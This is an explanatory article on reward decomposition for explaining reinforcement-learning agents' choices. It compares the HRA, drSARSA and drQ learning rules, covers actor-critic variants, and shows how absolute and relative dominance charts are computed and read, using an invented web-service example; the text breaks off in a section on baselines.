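# Showing which reward component drives a reinforcement-learning agent's choice of action

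## Rewards with several parts, and the question of which part drove a choice

Reward decomposition is a technique for explaining the decisions of software that learns to act by trial and error. Designers usually want such software to meet several goals at once. A delivery robot, for instance, should arrive quickly without hitting anyone or draining its battery. Designers typically score each goal and train the software to maximize the total. Reward decomposition keeps a separate forecast of each goal's score for every available option, so that a person can inspect a decision and look for the goal that dominated it.

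Reward decomposition is a technique in explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), which reviews more than 250 papers, sorts methods by whether they explain an agent's behaviour as a whole, one stretch of that behaviour, or a single choice of action. It places reward decomposition in the last group. An earlier survey with the same title (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) places it among methods that trace behaviour back to the training process or the definition of the task. Both placements make sense, since the technique explains one choice at a time and does so in terms of the reward function.

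### Agents, rewards and action values

Reinforcement learning involves an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the state (a description of the current situation) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. In a racing game, the state could be the car's position and speed, the actions steering and braking, and the reward a point for progress and a large penalty for a crash. At first, the agent doesn't know how the environment responds to its actions or which actions earn reward, so it has to find out by trying them.

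A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. It assigns to every state either one action or a probability for each possible action. Researchers usually describe the set-up as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

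The discount factor, written $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's objective is the discounted sum of all future rewards, called the return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. A low $\gamma$ puts nearly all the weight on the next few steps. In a task with no natural end, $\gamma$ must be below 1, or the sum could grow without limit.

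Most of what follows rests on one more quantity, the action value. For a policy $\pi$, the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that might happen, since both the environment and the policy can involve chance. Only the first action is fixed, so the value of braking is the value of braking now and driving as usual afterwards, not of braking for the rest of the race.

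In small problems the agent can store its estimates of $Q$ in a table, with one entry for each state and action. Larger problems need a neural network that takes in the state and outputs an estimate for every action. After training, the agent usually chooses greedily, which means it takes the action with the highest estimate in the current state. During training it also sometimes tries other actions to learn about them. Some algorithms adjust the policy directly and never compute action values, so the form of reward decomposition described here does not apply to them.

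### What one number leaves out

A greedy agent takes the action with the highest $Q$, but knowing this explains very little about why it preferred that action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a racing game in which a car swerves. The car may have swerved to get closer to the goal, which brings reward, or to get away from an obstacle, which avoids a crash penalty. Both reasons raise the $Q$ of swerving, so the action values show that the agent prefers to swerve, and by how much, but not which reason is behind the preference.

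Knowing which part of the reward made the car swerve helps people predict what it will do and repair it. A car that swerved because of an obstacle should go straight once the road is clear, but one that swerved towards the goal would swerve on an empty road too. If the swerve was a mistake, an engineer would look at the crash penalty in the first case and the reward for progress in the second.

*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, by Erwig, Fern and colleagues, describes an agent that has 100 steps to collect fruit from fixed locations on a grid. Lightning strikes at random, more often in some places than in others, and a strike ends the game. In one state, moving right has the highest action value. Erwig and colleagues write that this value "compresses the knowledge about the problem into a single value", so it doesn't show which fruit the agent is heading for or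 whether the other directions carry more risk of lightning. They split the reward into nine parts, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. This made the comparison with moving down easy, because moving right promised more from almost every fruit location and carried less danger. The comparison with moving up remained unclear because some of the parts favoured up, so someone still has to interpret the parts to explain the choice.

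Reward functions in practice often have this many parts or more. Juozapaitis and colleagues cite the video game Dota 2, where the reward adds up more than ten quantities, among them net worth, kills, deaths and assists. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) describes the parts of the reward in Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which an agent lands a simulated spacecraft. The agent earns reward for a successful landing and loses reward for crashing and for using its main and side engines. It also earns "shaping" rewards, which are hints that make learning easier, for staying upright, approaching the pad slowly and touching down on both legs. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the code for all eight of their test environments already computed such parts separately before adding them up, so they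 only had to pass the parts to the learning algorithm, which ordinarily receives only the sum.

### Reward channels, and why their values add up

A reward channel is one of the separately recorded parts of a reward that add up to the total. (Much of the literature calls it a reward component or a reward type.) If $R_c$ is the reward in channel $c$ and $w_c$ is the weight that the designer gives to that channel, the total reward is

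$$R(s,a) = \sum_c w_c R_c(s,a)$$

Each channel has an action value of its own. The channel value $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted future reward of channel $c$ alone that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and then follows its policy. The weighted sum of these channel values is exactly the ordinary action value, and the proof takes two lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^\pi(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_c w_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
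&= \sum_c w_c\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_c w_c\, Q_c^\pi(s,a)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line puts the split reward into the definition of $Q$. The second uses the linearity of expectation, the rule that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The rule holds even when the quantities depend on one another, as when a crash both brings a penalty and stops the car's progress.

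The proof does require the same policy $\pi$ in every term. Suppose that the value for progress were computed for a driver who cared only about progress, and the value for crashes for a driver who never left the pits. Their sum would combine a fast race with a race free of crashes, and no single way of driving delivers both. With positive weights, a sum of such values is never below the best total that any one policy could earn, and it is usually above it. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), each channel can learn the values of its own best policy, because those are easier to learn, and the paper notes that their sum differs from the true optimal action value. That may be acceptable for the sake of faster learning, but an explanation built on such values describes futures that the agent will not bring about.

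An agent with separate channel values adds up the weighted channel values of each action and takes the action with the largest sum. These values therefore account for the choice in full, even though they are estimates of future reward and can be inaccurate.

Requiring the reward to be a sum is less restrictive than it seems because, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, each channel can be any function of the state, including a nonlinear one. The channel values also don't include the weights, so a designer can change a weight and recompute the totals without any new learning. But the new totals evaluate the old policy, so they do not show what an agent would expect or do after retraining with the new weights.

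As van Seijen and colleagues observe, infinitely many decompositions of the reward add up to the same total, and the equation doesn't favor any of them. A designer could put all crash penalties in one channel, use a separate channel for each wall of the track, or even group half of the progress reward with the crash penalties. For fast learning, each channel should depend on few features of the state. An explanation needs channels that are meaningful to its reader, and the designer has to find these without help from the mathematics.

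### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers split rewards to build agents and speed up learning before they did so to explain an agent's choices. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed building a complex agent out of simpler subagents. Each subagent has its own reward function and reports its action values to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the largest sum. In some cases a subagent needs a much smaller set of states and actions than the full problem has. Van Seijen and colleagues split the reward to speed up learning, and their agent beat human scores at the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, describe both earlier papers as attempts to speed up learning, although van Seijen and colleagues saw the 2003 work as chiefly concerned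 with optimal behaviour. The turn to explanation came in 2018, when Erwig and colleagues let programmers label each reward with a type and used the labels to compare two options type by type. In 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2018 paper, added a method that learns separate values for each reward type, or channel. These values provably converge to the correct ones in problems small enough for a table. Feit, Metzger and Pohl (2022), in *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems*, then used channel values in XRL-DINE, a technique and dashboard for engineers whose software reconfigures itself while it runs. One of its displays is called "Reward Channel Dominance". *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to split the reward. The model reads the code of a reward function, identifies its components and rewrites the code to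 return each of them separately.

### A web service with three options

Feit and colleagues tested XRL-DINE on a simulated web application. The agent can add or remove servers and change the share of visitors who get optional content that takes more computing. Its reward has three channels: user satisfaction (weight 4), revenue (weight 2), and costs (weight 1). Satisfaction depends on how long visitors wait. It is 0.5 when the average delay is at most 0.02, falls linearly to −0.5 at a delay of 1, and falls more slowly after that. Revenue grows with the number of requests and with the share that include the optional content. Costs are negative and proportional to the number of servers in use.

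A smaller version of this service shows why channel values can be hard to read. The numbers below are invented. The agent can Keep its present servers, Add one or Remove one. All weights are 1, so the totals are plain sums.

| Channel value | Keep | Add | Remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | 20.0 | 20.2 | 18.4 |
| Revenue | 9.0 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Costs | −6.0 | −6.8 | −5.7 |
| Total | 23.0 | 22.7 | 21.3 |

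Every entry is a discounted sum over the future, but the action at the top of the column is taken only at the first step. The −6.8 under Add is the expected cost of adding a server now and then following the policy, which may well remove that server when traffic drops. Costs count as negative reward, so the best entry in that row is the one closest to zero.

The agent keeps its servers because Keep has the largest total, 23.0, which is only 0.3 more than Add. But Keep is second in each of the three channels. Satisfaction and revenue are highest under Add, and costs are lowest under Remove. Satisfaction contributes by far the largest number to Keep's total, but an agent with these same values and satisfaction as its only channel would have added a server. With costs alone, it would have removed one. This leaves open which channel drove the choice to keep the servers.

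## How separate values are learned for each channel

An agent learns its channel values from experience, and different learning rules can produce different values for the same rewards. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three rules, HRA, drSARSA and drQ, and argued that only drQ's values match how the agent behaves after training.

### Three rules that differ in one action

All three rules correct the agent's estimates a little after every step. Suppose the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, received the reward $r_c$ in channel $c$ and arrived in state $s'$. It then updates its estimate for that channel:

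$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The part in square brackets is the target. It adds the reward that just arrived to the agent's current estimate of what will follow, so the agent can learn without waiting for the end of the episode. To look up that estimate, the agent needs a next action $a'$, and this is the only point on which the rules differ:

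- **HRA**, the hybrid reward architecture of van Seijen and colleagues, uses the action with the highest value in channel $c$ alone: $a' = \arg\max_a Q_c(s',a)$. Each channel can have a different $a'$.
- **drSARSA** uses the action that the agent really takes next, even if it is a random one that the agent is trying out. It is a decomposed version of SARSA, an older algorithm.
- **drQ**, short for decomposed reward Q-learning, uses the action with the highest total: $a' = \arg\max_a \sum_c Q_c(s',a)$. Every channel has the same $a'$.

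The web service with three options shows the effect. Suppose it has just arrived in the state where Keep has a total of 23.0, Add 22.7 and Remove 21.3. The rules then put these values of $Q_c(s',a')$ into their targets:

| Rule | Satisfaction | Revenue | Costs | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRA | 20.2 (Add) | 9.3 (Add) | −5.7 (Remove) | 23.8 |
| drSARSA, if the agent happens to try Remove | 18.4 | 8.6 | −5.7 | 21.3 |
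| drQ | 20.0 (Keep) | 9.0 (Keep) | −6.0 (Keep) | 23.0 |

HRA's sum is higher than any single action's total because it combines the benefits of adding a server with the savings from removing one. drSARSA usually gives the same numbers as drQ because the agent usually chooses Keep. But if the agent picks at random on a tenth of its steps, the drSARSA sum averages 22.9.

### HRA and the illusion of control

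In a small problem, HRA's estimates converge to the values of each channel's own best policy, even though the agent chooses actions by the total. Russell and Zimdars had already found in 2003 that subagents that learn independently by Q-learning, as HRA's channels do, lead to suboptimal behaviour overall, whereas subagents that learn by SARSA lead to a globally optimal policy. With Q-learning, each learner's values are calculated as if that learner will choose every action from the next step on. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this problem the "illusion of control".

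An inflated total can also make the agent stand still forever. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analyses an agent that can collect one of two rewards or stand still. Collecting either reward ends the episode. Suppose each reward is worth 1 and has its own channel, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Collecting one of them has a total value of 1. Standing still has a value of 0.9 in each channel, because the best policy for that channel would collect its reward one step later. HRA adds these up to 1.8, so the agent stands still. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it makes the same choice again, and never collects a reward. Laroche and colleagues named such a state an attractor. They saw the effect in a maze game with fruit and ghosts, where an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close.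 A discount factor of 0.4 prevented this, but it made distant fruit nearly worthless, and learning became unstable when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

HRA did learn fast. On a 10 × 10 grid with five pieces of fruit, van Seijen and colleagues found that it clearly outperformed a deep Q-network (DQN), the standard neural-network form of Q-learning, when both used the same network. HRA did better still with a target that averages $Q_c(s',a')$ over all actions. The resulting channel values do add up consistently, but to the values of a policy that acts at random, so a chart of them would show what each action is worth if the agent acted randomly from then on.

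### Why drQ fits the greedy policy

drSARSA avoids the illusion of control, because every channel learns from the same action. Its values converge to the correct channel values of the policy that the agent follows during training. That policy includes random exploration, though, and engineers usually switch exploration off once training is over. An agent that learned to walk along a cliff while occasionally stumbling will have a negative value in its cliff channel, even if it never stumbles afterwards. Reducing exploration during training doesn't solve this. As Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions that the agent rejects, and the agent can learn these only by trying them often enough.

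drQ separates the action in the target from the action that the agent takes. The agent can go on exploring while every channel learns what would follow if it acted greedily from the next step on. Adding up the drQ targets of all channels (with weights of 1) gives the ordinary Q-learning target:

$$\sum_c \big[r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+)\big] = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

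The total therefore learns exactly as it would without any split, so existing proofs for Q-learning show that it converges to the optimal action values. Laroche and colleagues had already used this target, which they called "empathic" planning, and shown that its total solves the equation for the optimal values.

Those proofs don't cover the individual channels, and explanation depends on them. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each $Q_c(s,a)$ converges with probability one to $Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a)$, the value of that channel under the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The conditions are the usual ones for Q-learning in a table. The agent must update every pair of state and action infinitely often, and the learning rates must satisfy

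$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$$

The first sum ensures that the agent can correct an initial error of any size. The second makes the corrections shrink fast enough for random fluctuations to die out.

The usual proof that Q-learning converges relies on a contraction, in which each update, on average, shrinks the largest remaining error by a fixed factor. A single drQ channel lacks this property early in training, because the other channels' values affect which action its target uses. Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that a contraction exists after a finite number of updates. Roughly, once the greedy actions stop changing, each channel is only estimating the value of a fixed policy, which is much easier.

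This argument works only if each state has a single best action. If Keep and Add had the same optimal total, the greedy choice could continue switching between them. This wouldn't affect the total, but the channel values might not converge, because satisfaction and costs differ between the two actions.

In *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) proved that the total converges for a broad class of algorithms whose channels all learn from the action with the best total. They also cautioned that a single channel's value doesn't represent anything in particular, such as the expected return from that channel's rewards. This caution is fair during training, when the estimates mix the effects of many successive policies, but it no longer holds in the limit under the conditions of the 2019 theorem.

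drQ also gives up part of what made HRA fast. HRA can show each channel only the few features that matter to its own reward, such as the position of one piece of fruit. A drQ channel has to take account of what the whole agent will do next, and this may depend on all the other fruit. Laroche and colleagues lost their guarantee when they restricted each channel to its own features, although they never saw learning fail to converge in their experiments.

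### Neural networks and CliffWorld

For problems too large for a table, Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted DQN and named the result drDQN. Each channel has a network with parameters $\theta_c$, and the channels can share their first layers. As in DQN, the agent stores its experiences in a memory and trains on random batches of them. It also keeps an older copy of the parameters, $\theta'_c$, for computing targets, so that the targets don't shift with every update. For a batch of $k$ experiences $(s_i, a_i, \vec r_i, s'_i)$, the loss for channel $c$ is

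$$L(\theta_c) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(y_{c,i} - Q_c(s_i,a_i;\theta_c)\big)^2$$

$$y_{c,i} = \begin{cases} r_{c,i} & \text{if } s'_i \text{ ends the episode} \\ r_{c,i} + \gamma\,Q_c(s'_i,a_i^+;\theta'_c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$a_i^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s'_i,a';\theta'_c)$$

Replacing $a_i^+$ with each channel's own best action gives a deep version of HRA, while sampling $a_i^+$ from the exploration policy gives a deep version of drSARSA. The convergence theorem covers only values stored in tables, so the accuracy of values learned by neural networks has to be tested experimentally.

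Juozapaitis and colleagues ran such an experiment in CliffWorld, a grid small enough for them to compute the true channel values. It has four channels. The agent loses 10 points for falling off a cliff and 20 for meeting a monster (2 in the caption of the paper's map). It gains 10 for gold bars, 1 for one treasure chest and 15 for another lower on the map. Cliffs, monsters and treasure end the episode, but gold doesn't. The best policy goes around the cliffs to the larger treasure and avoids the monster.

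The researchers averaged the learning curves over five runs, with ten test games at each point. drDQN and deep drSARSA learned the optimal policy, but HRA did not. At various points in training, the researchers also computed the greedy policy's exact channel values from the known rules of the grid and measured their average absolute difference from the learned values. The difference fell almost to zero for drDQN and drSARSA but stayed large for HRA.

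This is good evidence against HRA as a basis for explanation, but it is less informative about the other two rules. drSARSA's theoretical flaw made almost no difference here, so the main reason to prefer drQ over drSARSA is the argument about exploration. The networks were also linear and received only the agent's position, with one input per cell, so they were equivalent to a table. CliffWorld therefore didn't test how accurate drDQN's values are when a network has to generalize.

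HRA failed because of one cell, directly below the larger treasure. The agent should have gone up, but it went right, hit the wall and stayed in the cell until the episode timed out. In the treasure channel, bumping into the wall only lowered the value from 15 to 14.85, because the agent could still collect the treasure one step later and the discount factor was 0.99. In the gold channel, going up was worth nothing because it ends the episode, while every other action left time to walk back for the gold among the cliffs. HRA added the two values, so it counted both the treasure and gold collected after the treasure should already have ended the episode, which no policy can earn. The agent therefore kept postponing the treasure and never went to fetch the gold.

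HRA did badly in Lunar Lander too, where its policy got steadily worse and the lander crashed. Just before one crash, the values were higher for doing nothing than for firing the main engine, because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and tilting.

Researchers nevertheless kept using HRA's values for explanations. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues used HRA's separate targets to train agents for a highway simulation and for Ms. Pac-Man, then showed people bar charts of the channel values. They checked that HRA learned to drive on the highway about as well as an agent with an undivided reward, but this check doesn't show whether the channel values were accurate.

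### Continuous actions

HRA and drQ have to compare all available actions, which is impossible when an action is a continuous quantity such as the torque on a robot's joint. Actor-critic algorithms avoid this comparison by training an actor network, which proposes an action, and a critic network, which estimates the action's value. The actor learns to propose actions with higher estimated values.

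MacGlashan and colleagues gave a general method for splitting the critic into one output per channel. The method trains each output on its own channel's reward with the algorithm's usual rule, then adds the outputs together to improve the actor. Their main example, SAC-D, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous control. The target for channel $i$ is $r_i + \gamma\,Q_i(s',a')$, where $a'$ comes from the current actor and is the same for every channel. The channel values therefore all describe one policy, as they do in drQ. That policy includes some randomness, but the researchers tested their agents with the actor's average action, so a little of drSARSA's mismatch remains.

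SAC rewards the agent for keeping its actions unpredictable, which prevents it from settling on one behaviour too early. SAC-D treats this entropy bonus as an extra channel with the reward $-\alpha \log \pi(a'|s')$, where $\alpha$ is now the weight of the bonus. Without this channel, the channels' values wouldn't add up to the total that the actor maximizes.

SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because the actor tends to favour actions whose values are overestimated. SAC-D takes all its channel values from the critic with the lower total. Taking the lower value in each channel separately would be too pessimistic. Suppose that one critic estimates satisfaction, revenue and costs at 20.0, 9.0 and −6.0, a total of 23.0, and the other at 19.6, 9.5 and −5.8, a total of 23.3. The lower values in each channel are 19.6, 9.0 and −6.0, which sum to 22.6, less than either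 critic's total.

The channels also share most of the critic's network, so an update that improves one can damage another. MacGlashan and colleagues added an existing method, Conflict-Averse Gradient descent (CAGrad), to one version of SAC-D. At every step, CAGrad reweights the channels' updates so that the channel that benefits least still improves as much as possible. In practice, it gave less weight to channels with large errors, which kept them from dominating the shared network.

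The researchers compared these versions with ordinary SAC in eight environments: Lunar Lander, two versions of a two-legged walker on rough ground, and five simulated bodies that learn to run or hop. They ran ten trials in each, using others' published settings for SAC. The naive version, which took the lower estimate channel by channel, did significantly worse than SAC overall. SAC-D with CAGrad did slightly better than SAC, though its scores varied more. SAC-D without CAGrad was similar to SAC or slightly worse in seven environments, and much worse in Ant, where a four-legged body learns to run.

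The trouble in Ant came from rare failures. Even an untrained ant seldom ends an episode by failing, so the agent's memory held few examples. When a failure occurred, the future rewards for progress and health and the future costs of movement all dropped to zero at once, which produced a large error in each channel. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that SAC was less affected because positive and negative channels partly cancel in the total. When they removed failures from the environment, SAC-D's performance came much closer to SAC's.

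Splitting the critic also slows training. On the harder walker, SAC ran at 174 training steps per second, SAC-D at 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad at 26. SAC-D with CAGrad partly made up for its slower training by significantly outperforming SAC in this environment. The advantage remained after the researchers ruled out differences in how fast each algorithm collected data. The separate values also let them measure each channel's influence on the agent's actions.

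### Per-channel values in newer algorithms

Several later algorithms dropped HRA's separate maximum for each channel. In RD² (2020), all channels learn from the action with the best total, as in drQ. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares RD²'s loss with HRA's. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a two-legged robot with one critic output per reward component. It replaces HRA's maximum with the shared policy's action, on the grounds that HRA ignores how the other components affect the overall value.

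Recent work on robots splits values mainly to improve training. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) gives each reward component its own branch of the value network and uses a language model to produce rules for weighting the components. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) also learns one value per component. When the policy updates for two components conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of the lower-priority update. Its critic estimates the value of a state, not of each action in that state, so it can show that a robot is likely to use a lot of energy from its current state, but not whether another action would have used less.

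*Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) applies the idea to agents that must reach a series of goals. Its critic uses one network to estimate the return from each goal separately, then adds up the estimates. The network's input therefore stays the same size however long the series is. The paper cites Juozapaitis and colleagues to support the claim that this sum preserves the overall value.

### Errors that a total hides

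Channel values can also reveal mistakes that cancel out in the total. Suppose the web service's agent estimated the value of Keep as 13.0 for satisfaction, 9.0 for revenue and +1.0 for costs. The total would still be 23.0, and the agent would still keep its servers. But costs in this service are always negative, so an engineer who saw the separate values would know that the cost estimate was wrong.

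Juozapaitis and colleagues found such an error in Lunar Lander, where HRA predicted huge positive values for channels that contain only penalties, such as the one for high speed. They traced the problem to Adam, a common algorithm for training neural networks, which adapts the size of its updates. Early in training, these updates could push a penalty's estimate slightly above zero. That estimate then entered the targets for other estimates, and the error grew. HRA's maximum over actions probably made this worse, since it favors estimates that are too high.

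MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder form in SAC-D. After the agent had learned to land, its predictions for the crash channel hovered around zero and were sometimes positive. Because the sign of a pure penalty is known in advance, they could build it into the target:

$$y_{\text{crash}} = \min\big(0,\; r_{\text{crash}} + \gamma\,Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\big)$$

The researchers also added a term to the loss that penalizes positive predictions. The constraints kept the crash values negative and made them easier to interpret, but the agent did not learn to land any better. The researchers ran this test with a memory of 20,000 past steps instead of the usual million, because the wrong signs were most pronounced with the smaller memory.

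A channel's value can be inaccurate even when its sign is right. In the same environment, MacGlashan and colleagues compared each channel's predictions with the rewards that followed. Most matched well, but the prediction for the landing reward went flat at the end of the episode, when it should have been rising. The simulator gives this reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change in between, so the agent could not tell how soon the reward would come. The researchers added an input that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving. In a test on 200 successful landings, this cut the typical prediction error over the last 25 steps from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the true values from 0.52 to almost 1.

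## How a dominance chart is computed and read

The small web service has three actions and three channels, so anyone examining a single decision has to read nine learned channel values, and the agent makes a new decision at every time step. Feit and colleagues turned such values into two charts, which they called absolute and relative "Reward Channel Dominance". Both charts use the same channel values and rank the actions in the same order, but a different channel can appear most important in each.

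### Absolute dominance

Absolute dominance shows the raw channel values $Q_c(s,a)$ of every action in one state. XRL-DINE draws it as a stacked column chart, with one column for each action and one colour for each channel. If the channels have weights other than 1, the chart has to use the weighted values, or its columns may rank the actions differently from the agent. For example, if costs had a weight of 3 and the channel values stayed the same, the totals would be 11.0 for Keep, 9.1 for Add and 9.9 for Remove. The agent would then rank Add last, but unweighted columns would still put it second.

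The web service's chart is awkward to read. Costs are negative, so they appear below the zero line, while satisfaction and revenue appear above it. The Keep column runs from −6.0 to 29.0, and the Add column from −6.8 to 29.5. Add is taller above the line, but Keep has the higher total, which a reader can find only by subtracting the part below the line from the part above it. The totals also differ by only 0.3, less than 1% of the chart's span of just over 36. The absolute chart that Feit and colleagues published has an axis from −20 to 40.

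Septon and colleagues also showed people raw channel values. Their highway chart had bars for every action, but their Ms. Pac-Man chart had bars only for the action with the highest total. In one example, the tallest bar is for eating normal pills, and the caption calls this the largest component affecting the agent's behaviour in that state. But the maze contains so many normal pills that this bar might be just as tall for every other direction. A reader who sees only one action can't tell whether the pills influenced the choice of direction.

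### Relative dominance

Feit and colleagues added a second chart because raw action values have no fixed bounds, can be negative and can differ widely between channels. Relative dominance subtracts from each channel value the value of that channel's worst action:

$$D_c(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) - \min_{a'} Q_c(s,a')$$

In the web service, Remove is the worst action for satisfaction (18.4) and revenue (8.6), and Add is the worst for costs (−6.8). Subtracting these three numbers gives:

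| Relative value | Keep | Add | Remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Revenue | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Costs | 0.8 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Column height | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

No value is negative now, so each column starts at zero and its height is the sum of its coloured segments. The column for Keep is visibly the tallest. Satisfaction makes up 57% of it, costs 29% and revenue 14%. In the published example, the axis of the relative chart runs only from 0 to 3, which makes small differences between actions much easier to see.

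The subtraction also removes the effect of any arbitrary constant added to a reward component. Feit and colleagues could have made every satisfaction score 0.5 higher, so that a fast site earned 1 instead of 0.5. This would not change any decision in a service that never stops running, but with a discount factor of 0.98 it would raise every satisfaction value by 0.5/(1 − 0.98) = 25. Satisfaction would then far exceed the other channels in the absolute chart, while the relative chart would stay the same.

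The relative chart subtracts each channel's lowest value but keeps the spread between its best and worst actions, so the channels are still not on a common scale. A channel whose values vary a lot from action to action will take up most of the chart.

Feit and colleagues kept both charts because the conversion may lose information, such as the overall level of each channel. If all three satisfaction values were 40 lower, at −20.0, −19.8 and −21.6, the relative chart would look the same, even though the agent would expect slow pages and unhappy visitors whatever it did. The relative chart can also hide some learning errors that separate values would otherwise reveal. If the agent's cost values were 7 too high for every action, the absolute chart would show impossible positive values, but the relative chart would not change.

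### Why the subtraction preserves the ranking

Let $m_c(s)$ be the lowest value in channel $c$ over all actions in state $s$. The height of an action's column in the relative chart is

$$\sum_c D_c(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a) - \sum_c m_c(s) = Q(s,a) - M(s)$$

where $M(s)$ is the sum of the lowest values, with any weights already included in the channel values. This number depends on the state but not on the action, so the chart lowers every total by the same amount. For any two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, the amount cancels:

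$$\big[Q(s,a_1) - M(s)\big] - \big[Q(s,a_2) - M(s)\big] = Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)$$

The action with the highest total therefore has the tallest column, and the gaps between columns equal the gaps between totals. In the web service, $M(s)$ is 18.4 + 8.6 − 6.8 = 20.2. Subtracting it from the totals of 23.0, 22.7 and 21.3 gives column heights of 2.8, 2.5 and 1.1, so Keep still leads Add by 0.3. The same is true within each channel, so the height of each colour differs between columns by the same amount as that channel's values.

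The proof would also work for any other number that is the same for every action. A common neural network design relies on this. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the estimate of an action's value into the value of being in the state and the "advantage" of taking that action there. The action values alone don't determine the split, because adding a constant to the state value and subtracting it from every advantage leaves the sum unchanged. To make the split unique, the researchers tried subtracting either the largest or the average advantage from each advantage. Subtracting the largest makes the first part an estimate of the state's true value. Subtracting the average leaves that part off by a constant but made training more stable, so they used the average in all their reported experiments. Neither version changes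 the ranking of the actions. *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (2025) proposes an algorithm that sets the constant through regularization instead of subtraction.

These researchers only needed the network to choose good actions, so they could pick whatever constant made learning work best. A dominance chart also has to show how much each channel contributes, and the choice of constant greatly affects this.

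### The five parts of the dashboard

In XRL-DINE, the two dominance charts are the most detailed part of a dashboard that otherwise follows the agent over time. The dashboard has five parts:

1. A line graph of the state, such as the number of servers and the rate of requests. The dashboard rescales each variable by its average and standard deviation so that quantities with different units fit on one graph.
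2. A graph of the rewards received in each channel, with marks at local minima and maxima. To find a maximum, XRL-DINE predicts the next state for every possible action and checks whether all of these states have a lower value than the present one. A minimum is the reverse. The predictions come from a separate neural network that learns from the agent's stored experiences.
3. The sequence of actions that the agent chose.
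4. The time steps at which some channel clearly preferred another action, coloured by channel.
5. The absolute and relative dominance charts.

Each channel has the same colour throughout, and hovering over one element highlights the same time step in the others. An engineer might notice in the fourth part that removing a server was repeatedly the best action for the costs channel, then select one of those steps to see its columns.

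According to *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023), the tallest relative column marks the action the agent chose, and the channel with the largest share of that column "contributed most" to the decision. The paper adds that the absolute chart would show the same thing less clearly because its values are so close together.

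The proof supports the first part of this reading. The rest is less certain, because the largest colour in a column can differ between the two charts. Satisfaction is the largest part of the Remove column in the absolute chart, at 18.4, but in the relative chart that column consists entirely of costs. This is because an agent that removes a server can still expect plenty of satisfaction, but it can expect even more from either of the other two actions. In the Keep column, satisfaction happens to be the largest part in both charts.

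### How the baseline changes the shares

A baseline is the value that a chart subtracts in each channel before it compares them. If the baseline for channel $c$ is $b_c$, the channel's share of an action's column is

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{Q_c(s,a) - b_c}{Q(s,a) - \sum_k b_k}$$

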